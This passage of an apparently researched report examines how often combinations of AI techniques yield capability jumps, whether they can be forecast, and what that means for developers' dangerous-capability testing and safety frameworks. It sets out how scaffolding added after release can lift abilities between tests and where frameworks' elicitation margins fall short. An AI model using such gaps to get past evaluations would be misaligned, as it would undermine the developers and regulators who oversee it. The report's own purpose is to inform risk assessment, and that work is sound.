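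Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for published cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments of their own. They put Toolformer's gain at "over 20×" because it beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much compute. They warn that researchers may choose benchmarks on which their technique does well, and are more likely to include the larger model when the comparison makes the technique look good. Their own estimates of the gain from step-by-step reasoning were smaller when they used data from newer models.

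The survey covers techniques already known to work, so it is evidence of how large the gain is when a technique succeeds, but not of how often techniques succeed. Epoch AI's later estimate of about 10× for reasoning models falls in the same range.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI risk research institute MIRI, measures all kinds of progress together. It compares models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Older estimates, which covered only the main training, found a factor of about 3. Techniques like those in the survey may explain some of the difference, but small models can also learn from the output of larger ones, which saves compute without any new combination.

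### Why gains don't multiply

Four techniques that each give a 10× gain would give 10,000× together if their gains multiplied. Gains rarely multiply this way because techniques often fix the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong. A calculator would fix 20 of them and a Python interpreter 25, but both would fix the same 18 arithmetic errors, so together they would fix 27 problems instead of 45.

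When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes they tested in language-model training, the gain was 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), another small-scale study, found a combined gain of at most 3.5× from techniques that help at any scale.

Some additions don't help. Davidson and colleagues describe how DeepMind added six intended improvements, one after another, to AlphaCode, a system that solves programming problems. One version's success rate rose overall from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps lowered it slightly.

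Techniques usually overlap only in part. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compares scaffolds that different AI models built for the same smaller model, and finds that the scaffolds corrected partly different errors. Techniques can also help each other, as AlphaGo's policy network and tree search did. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* concludes that there is too little data to predict how well post-training enhancements combine, and calls for experiments.

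Some gains also grow with scale, such as the transformer's. If one technique's gain was measured in a small experiment and another's in a large one, multiplying them gives a number that may not apply at either scale.

### Rainbow joined six improvements

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test of combining published techniques. It built on DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. DQN itself combined reinforcement learning, a convolutional network and a memory of past play. Researchers had since published many separate improvements to DQN, and *Rainbow* combined six of them in one program.

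The scores below are medians over 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert.

| Improvement | What it does | Score without the other improvements | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Corrects overestimates of future reward | 117% | Little change |
| Prioritized replay | Revisits the most informative experiences more often | 140%* | Large drop |
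| Dueling networks | Values the situation and the actions separately | 151%* | Little change |
| Multi-step learning | Learns from several rewards in a row | not reported | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the spread of possible rewards | 164% | Clear drop |
| Noisy networks | Uses learned randomness to explore | 118% | Smaller drop |

*These versions also used double Q-learning.

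DQN scored 79% and Rainbow 223%. Rainbow also learned much faster, matching DQN's best performance after 7 million of the 200 million frames of play in a full training run.

The gains still overlapped. The five improvements with separate scores gained a total of 219 points, each measured against the version it was added to. Rainbow combined those five with a sixth but gained only 144 points over DQN.

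Hessel and colleagues suggest that double Q-learning became nearly redundant because Rainbow's distributional learning could only predict rewards between −10 and +10. Actual rewards were often higher, so the program tended to underestimate them, which left little overestimation to correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that later researchers found different interactions between Rainbow's parts on smaller benchmarks.

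Rainbow is good evidence that combining proven techniques can work very well, but it isn't a basis for estimating how often combinations succeed. Hessel and colleagues chose improvements that had already succeeded and that addressed different problems.

### Most changes to the transformer didn't carry over

Estimating a hit rate requires a larger sample that is less skewed towards successes. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of published changes to the transformer. They built each change into the same program, trained the resulting models on the same data, and compared them with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

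Most of the changes did not meaningfully help. Of the 51 variants, 15 predicted text better than the standard model, often by tiny amounts. Five of the 15 were versions of a single idea, a different nonlinear function inside each layer. The changes that clearly helped were mostly simple, used more parameters or computation, or had been developed in the same code.

Narang and colleagues checked whether their tests might have been unfair to methods that need special settings by trying 25 other configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the first result, and none matched the standard transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

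In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer techniques and a model of 1.2 billion parameters. They tested 19 changes against a standard model on 12 benchmarks.

| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Better, even after correcting for the number of tests | 2 |
| Apparently better, but possibly by chance | 4 |
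| No clear difference | 7 |
| Worse | 6 |

Without the correction, 19 comparisons that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm would have a 62% chance of producing at least one. One of the two successful changes then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, which sets the smaller attention weights to zero, had raised average accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters from 48.3% to 49.2%.

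Three of the 19 changes paired two known techniques. None of them was clearly better at 1.2 billion parameters, but one had the highest score of any model at 3 billion. That result comes from a single training run, so it may be luck.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that about five of the 40 or more changes in the 2021 study (roughly 12%) gave a meaningful improvement. In their own study, 2 of 19 changes did (11%), or 1 of 19 (5%) if the change must also work in the larger model. The two studies used different techniques and tests, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that about one published change in ten gives a reliable improvement.

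None of these improvements looks large enough to be a capability jump. If the true rate of jumps were 4%, a sample of 70 changes would still contain none about 6% of the time, so these studies can't rule out a rate that high. Most of the changes also adjust a design that already worked well, which leaves less room for improvement than giving a language model its first search engine. And both studies used models far smaller than the largest ones, so they could have missed a change whose advantage grows with scale.

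### The failures nobody published

Nearly all the techniques in both studies came from papers that reported an improvement, so the success rate among everything people tried must be lower.

Psychology gives a rough idea of how much lower the true success rate may be than the published one. Results were positive in 96% of standard papers but 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish before the results were known. If missing failures explain the whole difference, slightly more than half of all attempts go unpublished, and a success rate based on published work is about twice the true rate.

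The gap is probably larger in machine learning, where a quick experiment may require very few resources. The automated research systems with complete logs made 35 to 50 attempts for every success, though many of those attempts were small adjustments. Two to ten serious attempts for each published combination seems a reasonable guess.

Some unpublished failures would have succeeded with a better component, just as writing Python failed for PaLM but worked for PAL. The share of attempts that succeed can therefore be low even if a sensible pairing is much more likely to work eventually.

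### A range for each rate

The ten systems at the start of this section can't be used to estimate the share of breakthroughs that were combinations, because they were chosen as examples of combinations. The survey by Davidson and colleagues is a better sample, because they chose techniques for their usefulness. By a loose count, 11 of the 16 entries in their summary (69%) mainly join existing techniques. Counting only those that connect a language model to ordinary software, such as a browser, a search procedure or a Python interpreter, leaves about seven (44%).

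The main training of language models is harder to classify. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the gain came from the transformer, so the share that came from combinations depends almost entirely on whether the transformer counts as one.

The CHIMERA database gives a rough denominator for the hit rate: 18,586 combinations that AI papers described from 2019 to 2024. If the seven of the ten systems that date from about those years were the only jumps, the rate would be 0.04%. The true figure is probably higher, because many less famous systems also improved sharply on some task. The two transformer studies suggest an upper limit of about 4%. If each published combination took two to ten attempts, the range would be 0.004% to 2% of attempts.

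| Rate | Range | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of breakthroughs that were combinations | 40–70% | The techniques in the 2023 survey resemble breakthroughs in general; components are published techniques that others could use as a unit |
| Hit rate, for capability jumps | 0.004–2%, with a middle guess of 0.1% | Changes to the transformer are a fair substitute for combinations; people make two to ten serious attempts for each one they publish |

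The hit rate is for an average combination that researchers considered worth trying. It would be higher for combinations in which one part has recently improved a lot and results can be checked automatically, as in several of the ten cases, but nobody has counted how many of those fail.

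## Whether the combinations could have been foreseen

Someone who foresees a combination may have foreseen any of four things:

1. that researchers will join two particular techniques
2. that the result will work
3. when it will work
4. what ability it will give

People have often foreseen either the techniques behind a breakthrough or its date, but not both. In 2014 Clark and Storkey suggested combining neural networks with search to play Go, but gave no date. Yamashita used a trend line to predict the date of the Go breakthrough almost correctly, without naming a technique.

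### Which ideas will meet

The likelihood that researchers will join two ideas is the easiest of the four to study, because published papers record every pairing. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) describes Science4Cast, a competition that tested how well anyone can predict new pairs. It used a network of 64,719 concepts extracted from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers from 1992 to 2020, with two concepts linked whenever one paper mentioned both. A forecasting method received the network as it stood in an earlier year and ranked 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they were to have a link by 2021.

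The measure of success was the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that came true ranks above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Suppose a list has five pairs, and the first and third come true. Comparing each of them with the three that didn't gives six comparisons. The first pair ranks above all three and the third ranks above two, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A random order scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

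The best methods reached 0.93 for new pairs, and above 0.995 for pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers. They mostly relied on simple, hand-picked properties of the network, such as how many neighbours two concepts share.

These scores overstate how well the methods predict, because AUC doesn't account for how rare the successes are. Between 1% and 3% of the 10 million pairs came true. If the figure is 2%, and a method catches 90% of the pairs that come true but also flags 15% of the rest, then about 11% of the pairs it flags will come true.

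| | Came true | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180,000 | 1,470,000 | 1,650,000 |
| Not flagged | 20,000 | 8,330,000 | 8,350,000 |
| All pairs | 200,000 | 9,800,000 | 10,000,000 |

The method is correct for only 180,000 of the 1,650,000 pairs it flags, or about 11%. That is over five times the rate from picking pairs at random, and the rate should be higher still for pairs at the top of the list.

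The problem is much worse when a forecaster has to consider every possible pair. In *Time-Aligned Evolving Concept Graphs for Scientific Relation Forecasting*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted which pairs of computer-vision concepts would form a definite relation within a year, such as one method using another or somebody combining the two. Of 24.9 billion eligible pairs, about 1.9 in a million did. Their system had an AUC of 0.972 but an average precision of only 0.006, so roughly one flagged pair in 170 was right, which is still about 3,000 times better than chance. If one in a thousand of those relations led to a capability jump, a forecaster would have to examine about 170,000 flagged pairs for each jump.

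Accuracy also varies from year to year, so a good score in one year is weak evidence about the next. Valente (2022), in *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power*, reports that the competition's example program had an AUC of 0.72 when predicting links for 2017 and 0.88 for 2020, with no retraining in between.

A new link in the Science4Cast network isn't necessarily a new combination of techniques, either, because the network's most connected concepts include "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale". A bigger problem is that a pair of ideas is new only the first time someone combines them. Researchers had given language models a calculator three years before PAL, and had combined neural networks with search in Go almost twenty years before AlphaGo. A method that looks for new pairs would not have flagged these old ones when they finally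 started to work.

### Whether a likely pair is an important one

In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) tried to predict which new pairs of concepts would be highly cited. They trained a neural network on links among 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics. For most citation thresholds, the network had an AUC above 0.9 at identifying which unlinked pairs would pass the threshold within three years.

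Most of that success came from predicting which pairs would appear at all, since a pair that never appears gets no citations. Gu and Krenn ran a second test using only the pairs that did appear, in which the network had to separate those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. The AUC fell to about 0.67, meaning that even with groups this far apart, the network ranked the wrong pair first in about a third of comparisons. Its top suggestion among the pairs nobody had studied was "renewable energy" with "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

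*Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts links between concepts in quantum computing up to five years ahead, with an AUC of about 0.95. The researchers say it forecasts precursors of breakthroughs, only some of which go on to have a large impact.

The pairs that are easiest to predict may be the less important ones. In 2023 Feng Shi and James Evans trained a model on tens of millions of papers and patents to predict which topics and sources new work would combine. Work whose combinations the model rated as unlikely was more likely to be in the top 10% by citations. If that holds for AI, a list of the most probable pairs will tend to leave out some of the most important ones. However, the finding is about citations, and the study of disruption by Li and colleagues pointed the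 other way. Most of the AI combinations in the earlier cases also joined well-known techniques from within the field, so they probably weren't very surprising by this measure.

### Which ideas will work

Predicting success is harder, even for specialists. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. They gave 45 pairs to 25 natural language processing researchers, and five researchers judged each pair.

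| Forecaster | Correct, 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 with extra training and a paper search | 64.4% |

The researchers' majority vote did no better than a coin toss. The 45 pairs were a difficult subset, so researchers might do better on typical ones. The best researchers' score of 60% is inflated, because Wen and colleagues identified them from their answers to the same questions. The trained model got seven more pairs right than the majority vote, and some of that lead could be luck. But it also scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

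Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored only about 52% on the full test. That isn't quite the same as guessing, because Wen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas. Someone who guessed at random each time would score 25% under that rule.

A much smaller model can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,600 pairs of ideas. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But the ideas in their main test came from the same years as those in the training data, so the model could have learned which kinds of technique were doing well in a given year, which a real forecaster wouldn't know yet.

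A forecaster who can choose the better of two ideas may still be unable to predict how large the gain will be, and a capability jump is by definition a large gain. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict the scores that resulted from 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. Three of the five had proposed and carried out the changes, but there was no sign that they favoured their own ideas. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would raise or lower the score 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that the actual results accounted for about half of the variation in them. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.38 and the open model Kimi K3 only 0.13.

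All five models predicted changes that were too small. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. A good forecaster with incomplete information should also predict too little in such cases, though Bansal and colleagues treat this as a systematic error. Most ideas that look excellent turn out to be ordinary, so the best single guess is always closer to the average than the most extreme results are. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have predicted about 1.0, less than Opus 5.5 did. So a forecaster can be well calibrated and still hardly ever predict a jump.

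Forecasts get better once an experiment has begun. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the settings, the code and the first 20% of a training run and asked them to predict the rest. In one set of runs, a change to the code took effect only after the visible part. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in this change. Assuming that the current leader would stay ahead was right 46% of the time. But no method reliably predicted which runs would eventually fail.

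All these tests involve modest changes to familiar tasks, which have thousands of similar results to learn from. An unfamiliar combination has far fewer similar results, and those can be misleading, as the weak results before PAL were.

### When, and with what ability

The best record of dated forecasts comes from a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, which asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Levermore (2023) checked the answers about six and a half years later. By his estimate, the researchers had expected AI to reach about nine milestones by then, and it had reached ten.

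Levermore also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, and they would have done worse if the time until each of their dates had been multiplied or divided by 1.5.

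That is a good forecast of the overall pace of progress, but weaker evidence that the researchers knew which abilities would come first. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be reached, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22. Levermore rounded many of the researchers' probabilities down, so their true score might be somewhat better. Their middle estimate was four years for winning at the video game *Angry Birds* and ten for writing good Python code, but by early 2023 AI could write the code and hadn't won the game. In general, text and programming advanced faster than the researchers expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly.

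The longest forecasts have been the least accurate. The median estimates were 35 years for winning the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, and 50 years for proving and generating top theorems. In 2023 both forecasts counted as accurate, because the researchers had given each milestone a low chance of happening by then and neither had happened. But AI has since solved most of the problems in a Putnam contest and, in 2026, open research problems, about forty years before the estimated date for top theorems.

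Knowing the components is not enough to predict the result. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models the main earlier papers that a real future paper built on and asking them to write its title and abstract. Another model then rated the similarity to the real version from 1 to 10. An accurate paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10, and one of the earlier papers, submitted as the answer, scored 4.3. GPT-5 scored 5.6, or 5.9 when it could also search the older literature, so it closed only about a quarter of the gap between repeating an earlier paper and describing the new one. When models were used to simulate a whole year of research, the papers they generated were less varied and less novel than the real ones.

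*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that experts tend to disagree about an advance until it arrives. Scientists on the Manhattan Project made widely different estimates of the first atomic bomb's power, and some expected it to fail completely. Engineers on the first transatlantic telegraph cable disagreed about how signals travel along a very long wire, which is partly why the cable failed after three weeks.

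Korzekwa describes three other patterns: the first version of a technology is nearly always poor, it improves quickly afterwards, and lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one. AutoGPT fits the first two well. But Korzekwa gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong, and the examples came mainly from technologies that people had already suggested as sudden advances.

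If the pattern of disagreement is real, an argument among experts isn't a sign that an advance is far away. Nor does it suggest the advance is close, because experts also disagree about ideas that never work, and nobody has counted how often.

### When several teams arrive together

Near-simultaneous discovery is sometimes taken as proof that an idea was ready to be discovered. If two teams each had the same idea in a random year of a thirty-year period, the chance that both had it in the same year would be 1 in 30. When this happens, a more likely explanation than chance is that something both teams needed had just become available.

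Some of the earlier cases look like this, such as the two papers on neural networks for Go in December 2014, and PAL and the very similar method another team released soon after. In both cases, a component had recently become good enough.

Publication dates exaggerate the coincidence, though. Researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, and a team that sees a rival's paper has a strong reason to release its own quickly. Other coincidences come from scheduled events. OpenAI and Google announced their Olympiad golds within days of each other, but the contest happens once a year, so the close timing shows very little. Their scores were also identical, as Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, which is slightly better evidence that the two companies had reached a similar level.

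Simultaneous discovery is also visible only afterwards. A forecaster can see beforehand that several teams are racing towards the same goal, and Korzekwa gives two examples. The teams that competed to fly across the Atlantic largely agreed on how to do it. Several teams also raced to build the first laser, but few researchers expected the winning design to work. Theodore Maiman won with a device that was less practical than his rivals' designs but much easier to get right. A race can therefore suggest that an advance is near without revealing which combination will succeed. Teams can also converge on an idea that fails, and those races are easily forgotten.

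### Sudden insights or smooth trends

How much warning to expect depends partly on whether AI progress comes in jumps. Yudkowsky and Christiano, who later bet on the Olympiad, argued about this at length in September 2021.

Yudkowsky's best argument is that a small change in technique can have a huge effect once it crosses a threshold. One of his examples is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons will dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 rounds. If the average is just 0.2% higher, at 1.001, they will grow to about 22 billion.

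Yudkowsky thinks a system that combines 95% of the final ideas may have almost none of the final effect. His example is that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points out that AlphaGo contained very little new technique and still broke the trend in Go. He describes AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as many pieces with scattered precedents that only DeepMind knew how to put together.

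Christiano's best argument is that before anyone can build an extremely capable system, someone can build a slightly worse one, and if that would be valuable, people will already have paid for it. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he adds that new inventions usually start out small and unimpressive, and that by the time they matter to the economy, a whole industry is improving them step by step. On this view, large jumps happen mainly where few people have been working, as in Go before DeepMind. He sees nuclear weapons as the most extreme case that is still plausible, and notes that they came from a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

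Yudkowsky and Christiano each have a good objection to the other's view. Yudkowsky suspects that people find the smooth graph afterwards by trying different measures until one fits. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his point by saying that progress may look gradual once you know what to plot, but not to people living through it. Christiano objects that Yudkowsky rarely says in advance which trend will break, which makes his view hard to test. Christiano also revised his position on Go in Yudkowsky's favour, raising his estimate of the lead of DeepMind's later, stronger programs from about five years to about ten after recalculating the gap from DeepMind's own ratings.

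Yudkowsky's win in the Olympiad bet didn't resolve the dispute. AI reached gold sooner than either bettor thought likely, but it got there by fairly small steps. Epoch AI points out that Google's Deep Think had solved a medium-hard problem from a similar American contest two months earlier.

The earlier cases suggest that both are right, but about different measurements. Broad averages have behaved mostly as Christiano expects. Even reasoning models, one of the largest changes in the field, only about doubled the rate of progress on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Individual abilities have improved much less smoothly. The same models were roughly four years ahead of the earlier pace on a single mathematics contest. The field was already attracting enormous investment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that money removes jumps. AI Impacts' survey of technologies does support Christiano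 on the largest jumps, since any one trend has only about a 0.1% chance a year of jumping a century ahead. But a jump of three or four years in one ability is far more common, and would be enough to surprise most forecasters.

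## What the record implies for anticipating dangerous capabilities

A safety test measures what a model can do with the tools and scaffold its testers use. Others can later raise the same model's abilities by building better software around it, without changing its parameters. For example, SWE-agent's interface made GPT-4 Turbo clearly better at fixing bugs, but it appeared about six months after the model's release, so nobody testing the model at release could have used it. An ability that helps people do serious harm could improve in the same way between two safety tests.

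### The risk between two tests

Suppose combinations that produce a jump in one dangerous ability arrive at an average rate of r a year. If they arrive independently and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one jump in t years is

P = 1 − exp(−r × t)

where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. With an invented rate of 0.5 jumps a year and tests six months apart, r × t is 0.25 and the risk is about 22%.

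The formula comes from dividing the period into many short steps. If 0.25 expected jumps are spread evenly over 182 days, each day has about a 0.14% chance of a jump. The chance of no jump in all 182 days is (1 − 0.25/182)¹⁸², or about 78%, so the chance of at least one is about 22%.

| Jumps per year | Tests 3 months apart | 6 months apart | 12 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
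| 0.5 | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 1 | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 2 | 39% | 63% | 86% |

When the chance of a capability jump between tests is small, testing twice as often roughly halves it. If jumps happen twice a year on average, testing every three months still leaves a 39% chance of a jump before the next test.

The rate is hard to estimate. It equals the number of relevant combinations people try each year multiplied by the hit rate. If people try 500 (also an invented number) and the hit rate is 0.1%, the middle guess from the earlier comparison of cases, the result is 0.5 jumps a year. But estimates of the hit rate ranged from 0.004% to 2%, which gives 0.02 to 10 jumps a year and a six-month risk of 1% to over 99%. The formula is therefore useful for comparing testing schedules, but present evidence is too weak to estimate a company's actual risk.

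Several of the assumptions are also doubtful. For example, jumps probably don't arrive independently, because one better model can make many old combinations work at once. If jumps always came in pairs and still averaged 0.5 a year, the chance of any jump within six months would fall to 12%, but each surprise would consist of two jumps.

The rate probably isn't constant, since automated research lets people try more combinations every year. If it started at 0.5 per year and grew steadily, doubling each year, the risk would be 26% in the first six months and 45% in the first six months of the second year.

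Not every jump makes a model dangerous. If only one in five is large enough to take a particular model past a dangerous level, such jumps occur at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the risk of one within six months is 5%. The share of jumps that are large enough depends on how far below that level the model was when its developer last tested it, which is why developers use safety margins.

Finally, the formula assumes that each test resets the elapsed time to zero. A retest does this only if the testers know about the new combination and build it well.

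### What the safety frameworks allow for

The leading developers publish policies that describe which abilities call for stronger safeguards and how the developers test for those abilities. The main current policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it, though OpenAI still cited the existing framework in September.

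| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for later gains | No fixed margin | Treats any single test as a lower bound | Alert thresholds slightly below the dangerous level |
| Elicitation | Leaves the method open | Best scaffolds available, with refusals nearly eliminated | Scaffolds and extra computing suited to each threat |
| New assessment | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus updates for much more capable or riskier models | New or changed deployments that might cross a threshold | New versions with materially greater abilities |

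Google DeepMind comes closest to planning for later combinations. Its testers try to assess the systems that people will probably build with a model, and its alert thresholds are meant to give warning before the next full assessment. It acknowledges that outsiders may try much harder than its own testers to elicit dangerous abilities. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited external accountability.

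All three policies tie most new assessments to something the developer does, such as releasing a stronger model. If outsiders built a much better scaffold for an existing model, Anthropic's policy would not clearly require an analysis before the next scheduled risk report. OpenAI commits to watching for new elicitation techniques and reassessing its tests as needed, but sets no deadline.

Earlier versions had more definite rules, several of them based on *effective compute*, a measure that counts improvements in algorithms as well as increases in computing power. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Its warning tests had to leave enough margin to cover those intervals. The current version doesn't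 include either interval.

Anthropic's 2023 policy also had a sixfold buffer, required testing every three months, and set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept that rule. It also required some headroom for techniques that a moderately resourced group could use, and informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round. The 2026 rewrite dropped the fixed triggers, and the current text no longer requires the headroom or the forecasts.

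Anthropic had reasonable grounds for dropping some of the numbers. It says the three-month schedule led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet predict how large a buffer should be. A sixfold buffer was probably too small. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was worth about a tenfold increase in compute, so this technique alone could have exceeded the buffer.

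The fixed rules made failures easier to see. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, which it still publishes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic found that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques such as written reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. The review appeared a month after OpenAI announced o1, whose score on a mathematics contest was about four years ahead of the earlier pace.

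Warnings also matter less if a developer isn't committed to acting on them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy still commits the company to delaying, but only in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

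### The European code and a margin in use

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company applies the code. OpenAI says it will update a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think the original justification no longer holds, for instance because further training has changed the model's abilities or new integrations have increased the risk. It may also run lighter tests when it suspects such a change.

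OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month. The first exception works only if somebody has tried the latest combinations of techniques, because otherwise the model will appear unchanged.

The same document commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety margins" without specifying their size. In practice, the company has treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. It did so with Astra on August 7, 2026 (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity when it had the right tools and access. The cautious rule therefore gave OpenAI about three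 and a half weeks' extra notice. But Astra was a new model that its developer was already testing, which is an easier case than an old model that somebody else has improved.

### SaferAI's forecast

A developer could set a better margin if it knew how quickly techniques added after training improve a model. Eli and Joel, researchers working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate this by extending Davidson and colleagues' survey and looking for a trend over time.

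They describe their results as very rough and partly guesswork, and conclude that the existing data are insufficient. They call for experiments on how well techniques combine and for tests on benchmarks closely related to dangerous abilities. An average over ordinary tasks could be badly misleading, since the same tool may help enormously with one task and not at all with another.

Even a rough rate would help estimate when a model could reach a dangerous level of capability. Suppose a model would need the equivalent of ten times more training compute to reach that level, and added techniques multiply its effective compute by g each year. It would get there after log(10) ÷ log(g) years.

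| Yearly gain from added techniques | Time until a tenfold margin is gone |
|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years |
| 5× | 1.4 years |

This assumes steady growth, but a single successful combination could use up most of the margin at once. It also assumes gains keep multiplying, although techniques often fix the same mistakes.

Eli and Joel argue that any assessment of the risk from a model being openly released or stolen should include later improvements. That seems right even though their numbers are uncertain, because leaving them out amounts to assuming the improvements are zero, and nearly all the evidence suggests they aren't.

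### Agents and biological design tools

For years, people have discussed the potential danger of combining language-model agents with *biological design tools*. These tools are programs, often trained on protein or gene data, that predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones. Most were built for scientists who know how to use them and interpret the results, but an agent might operate them for somebody without that expertise.

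OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included a broader version of this idea. It reserved its highest risk level for several abilities, including creating a biological threat without human intervention when connected to tools and equipment. The 2025 version keeps this threshold.

The main disagreement is about what limits a malicious project. People who expect a large effect argue that such projects lack specialist knowledge, and that an agent could supply it by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the output. The agent and the tool would then make up for each other's weaknesses, as language models and fuzzers do when searching for software flaws.

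Sceptics reply that design is only one stage of such a project. Someone still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, and a predicted design may not work. As an invented example, suppose a project has a 50% chance of getting the design right and a 2% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, for an overall chance of 1%. Perfect design software would raise the overall chance only to 2%, while help that raised the chance of laboratory success to 20% would raise the overall chance to 10%.

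The earlier cases give the sceptics some support. Six of the ten systems in the comparison had a quick, automatic way to check results. Biology mostly lacks one, because the real test is a slow physical experiment. This argument is weaker for the future, since better simulations and automated laboratories could make checking faster.

The companies' thresholds reflect different views of what is scarce. OpenAI's threshold mentions tools and equipment. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons depends on whether a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Google DeepMind's measures additional expected harm compared with a world without generative AI, regardless of where the help comes from.

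To measure any extra gain from combining an agent with a design tool, researchers would need to compare people who have neither, only the agent, only the design tool, and both, using harmless stand-in tasks. Testing the agent and the tool separately would miss that gain. Until there are convincing results from such comparisons, this is a case of partial foresight, because people have identified the combination but don't agree on whether it will add much, or when.

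### What to monitor

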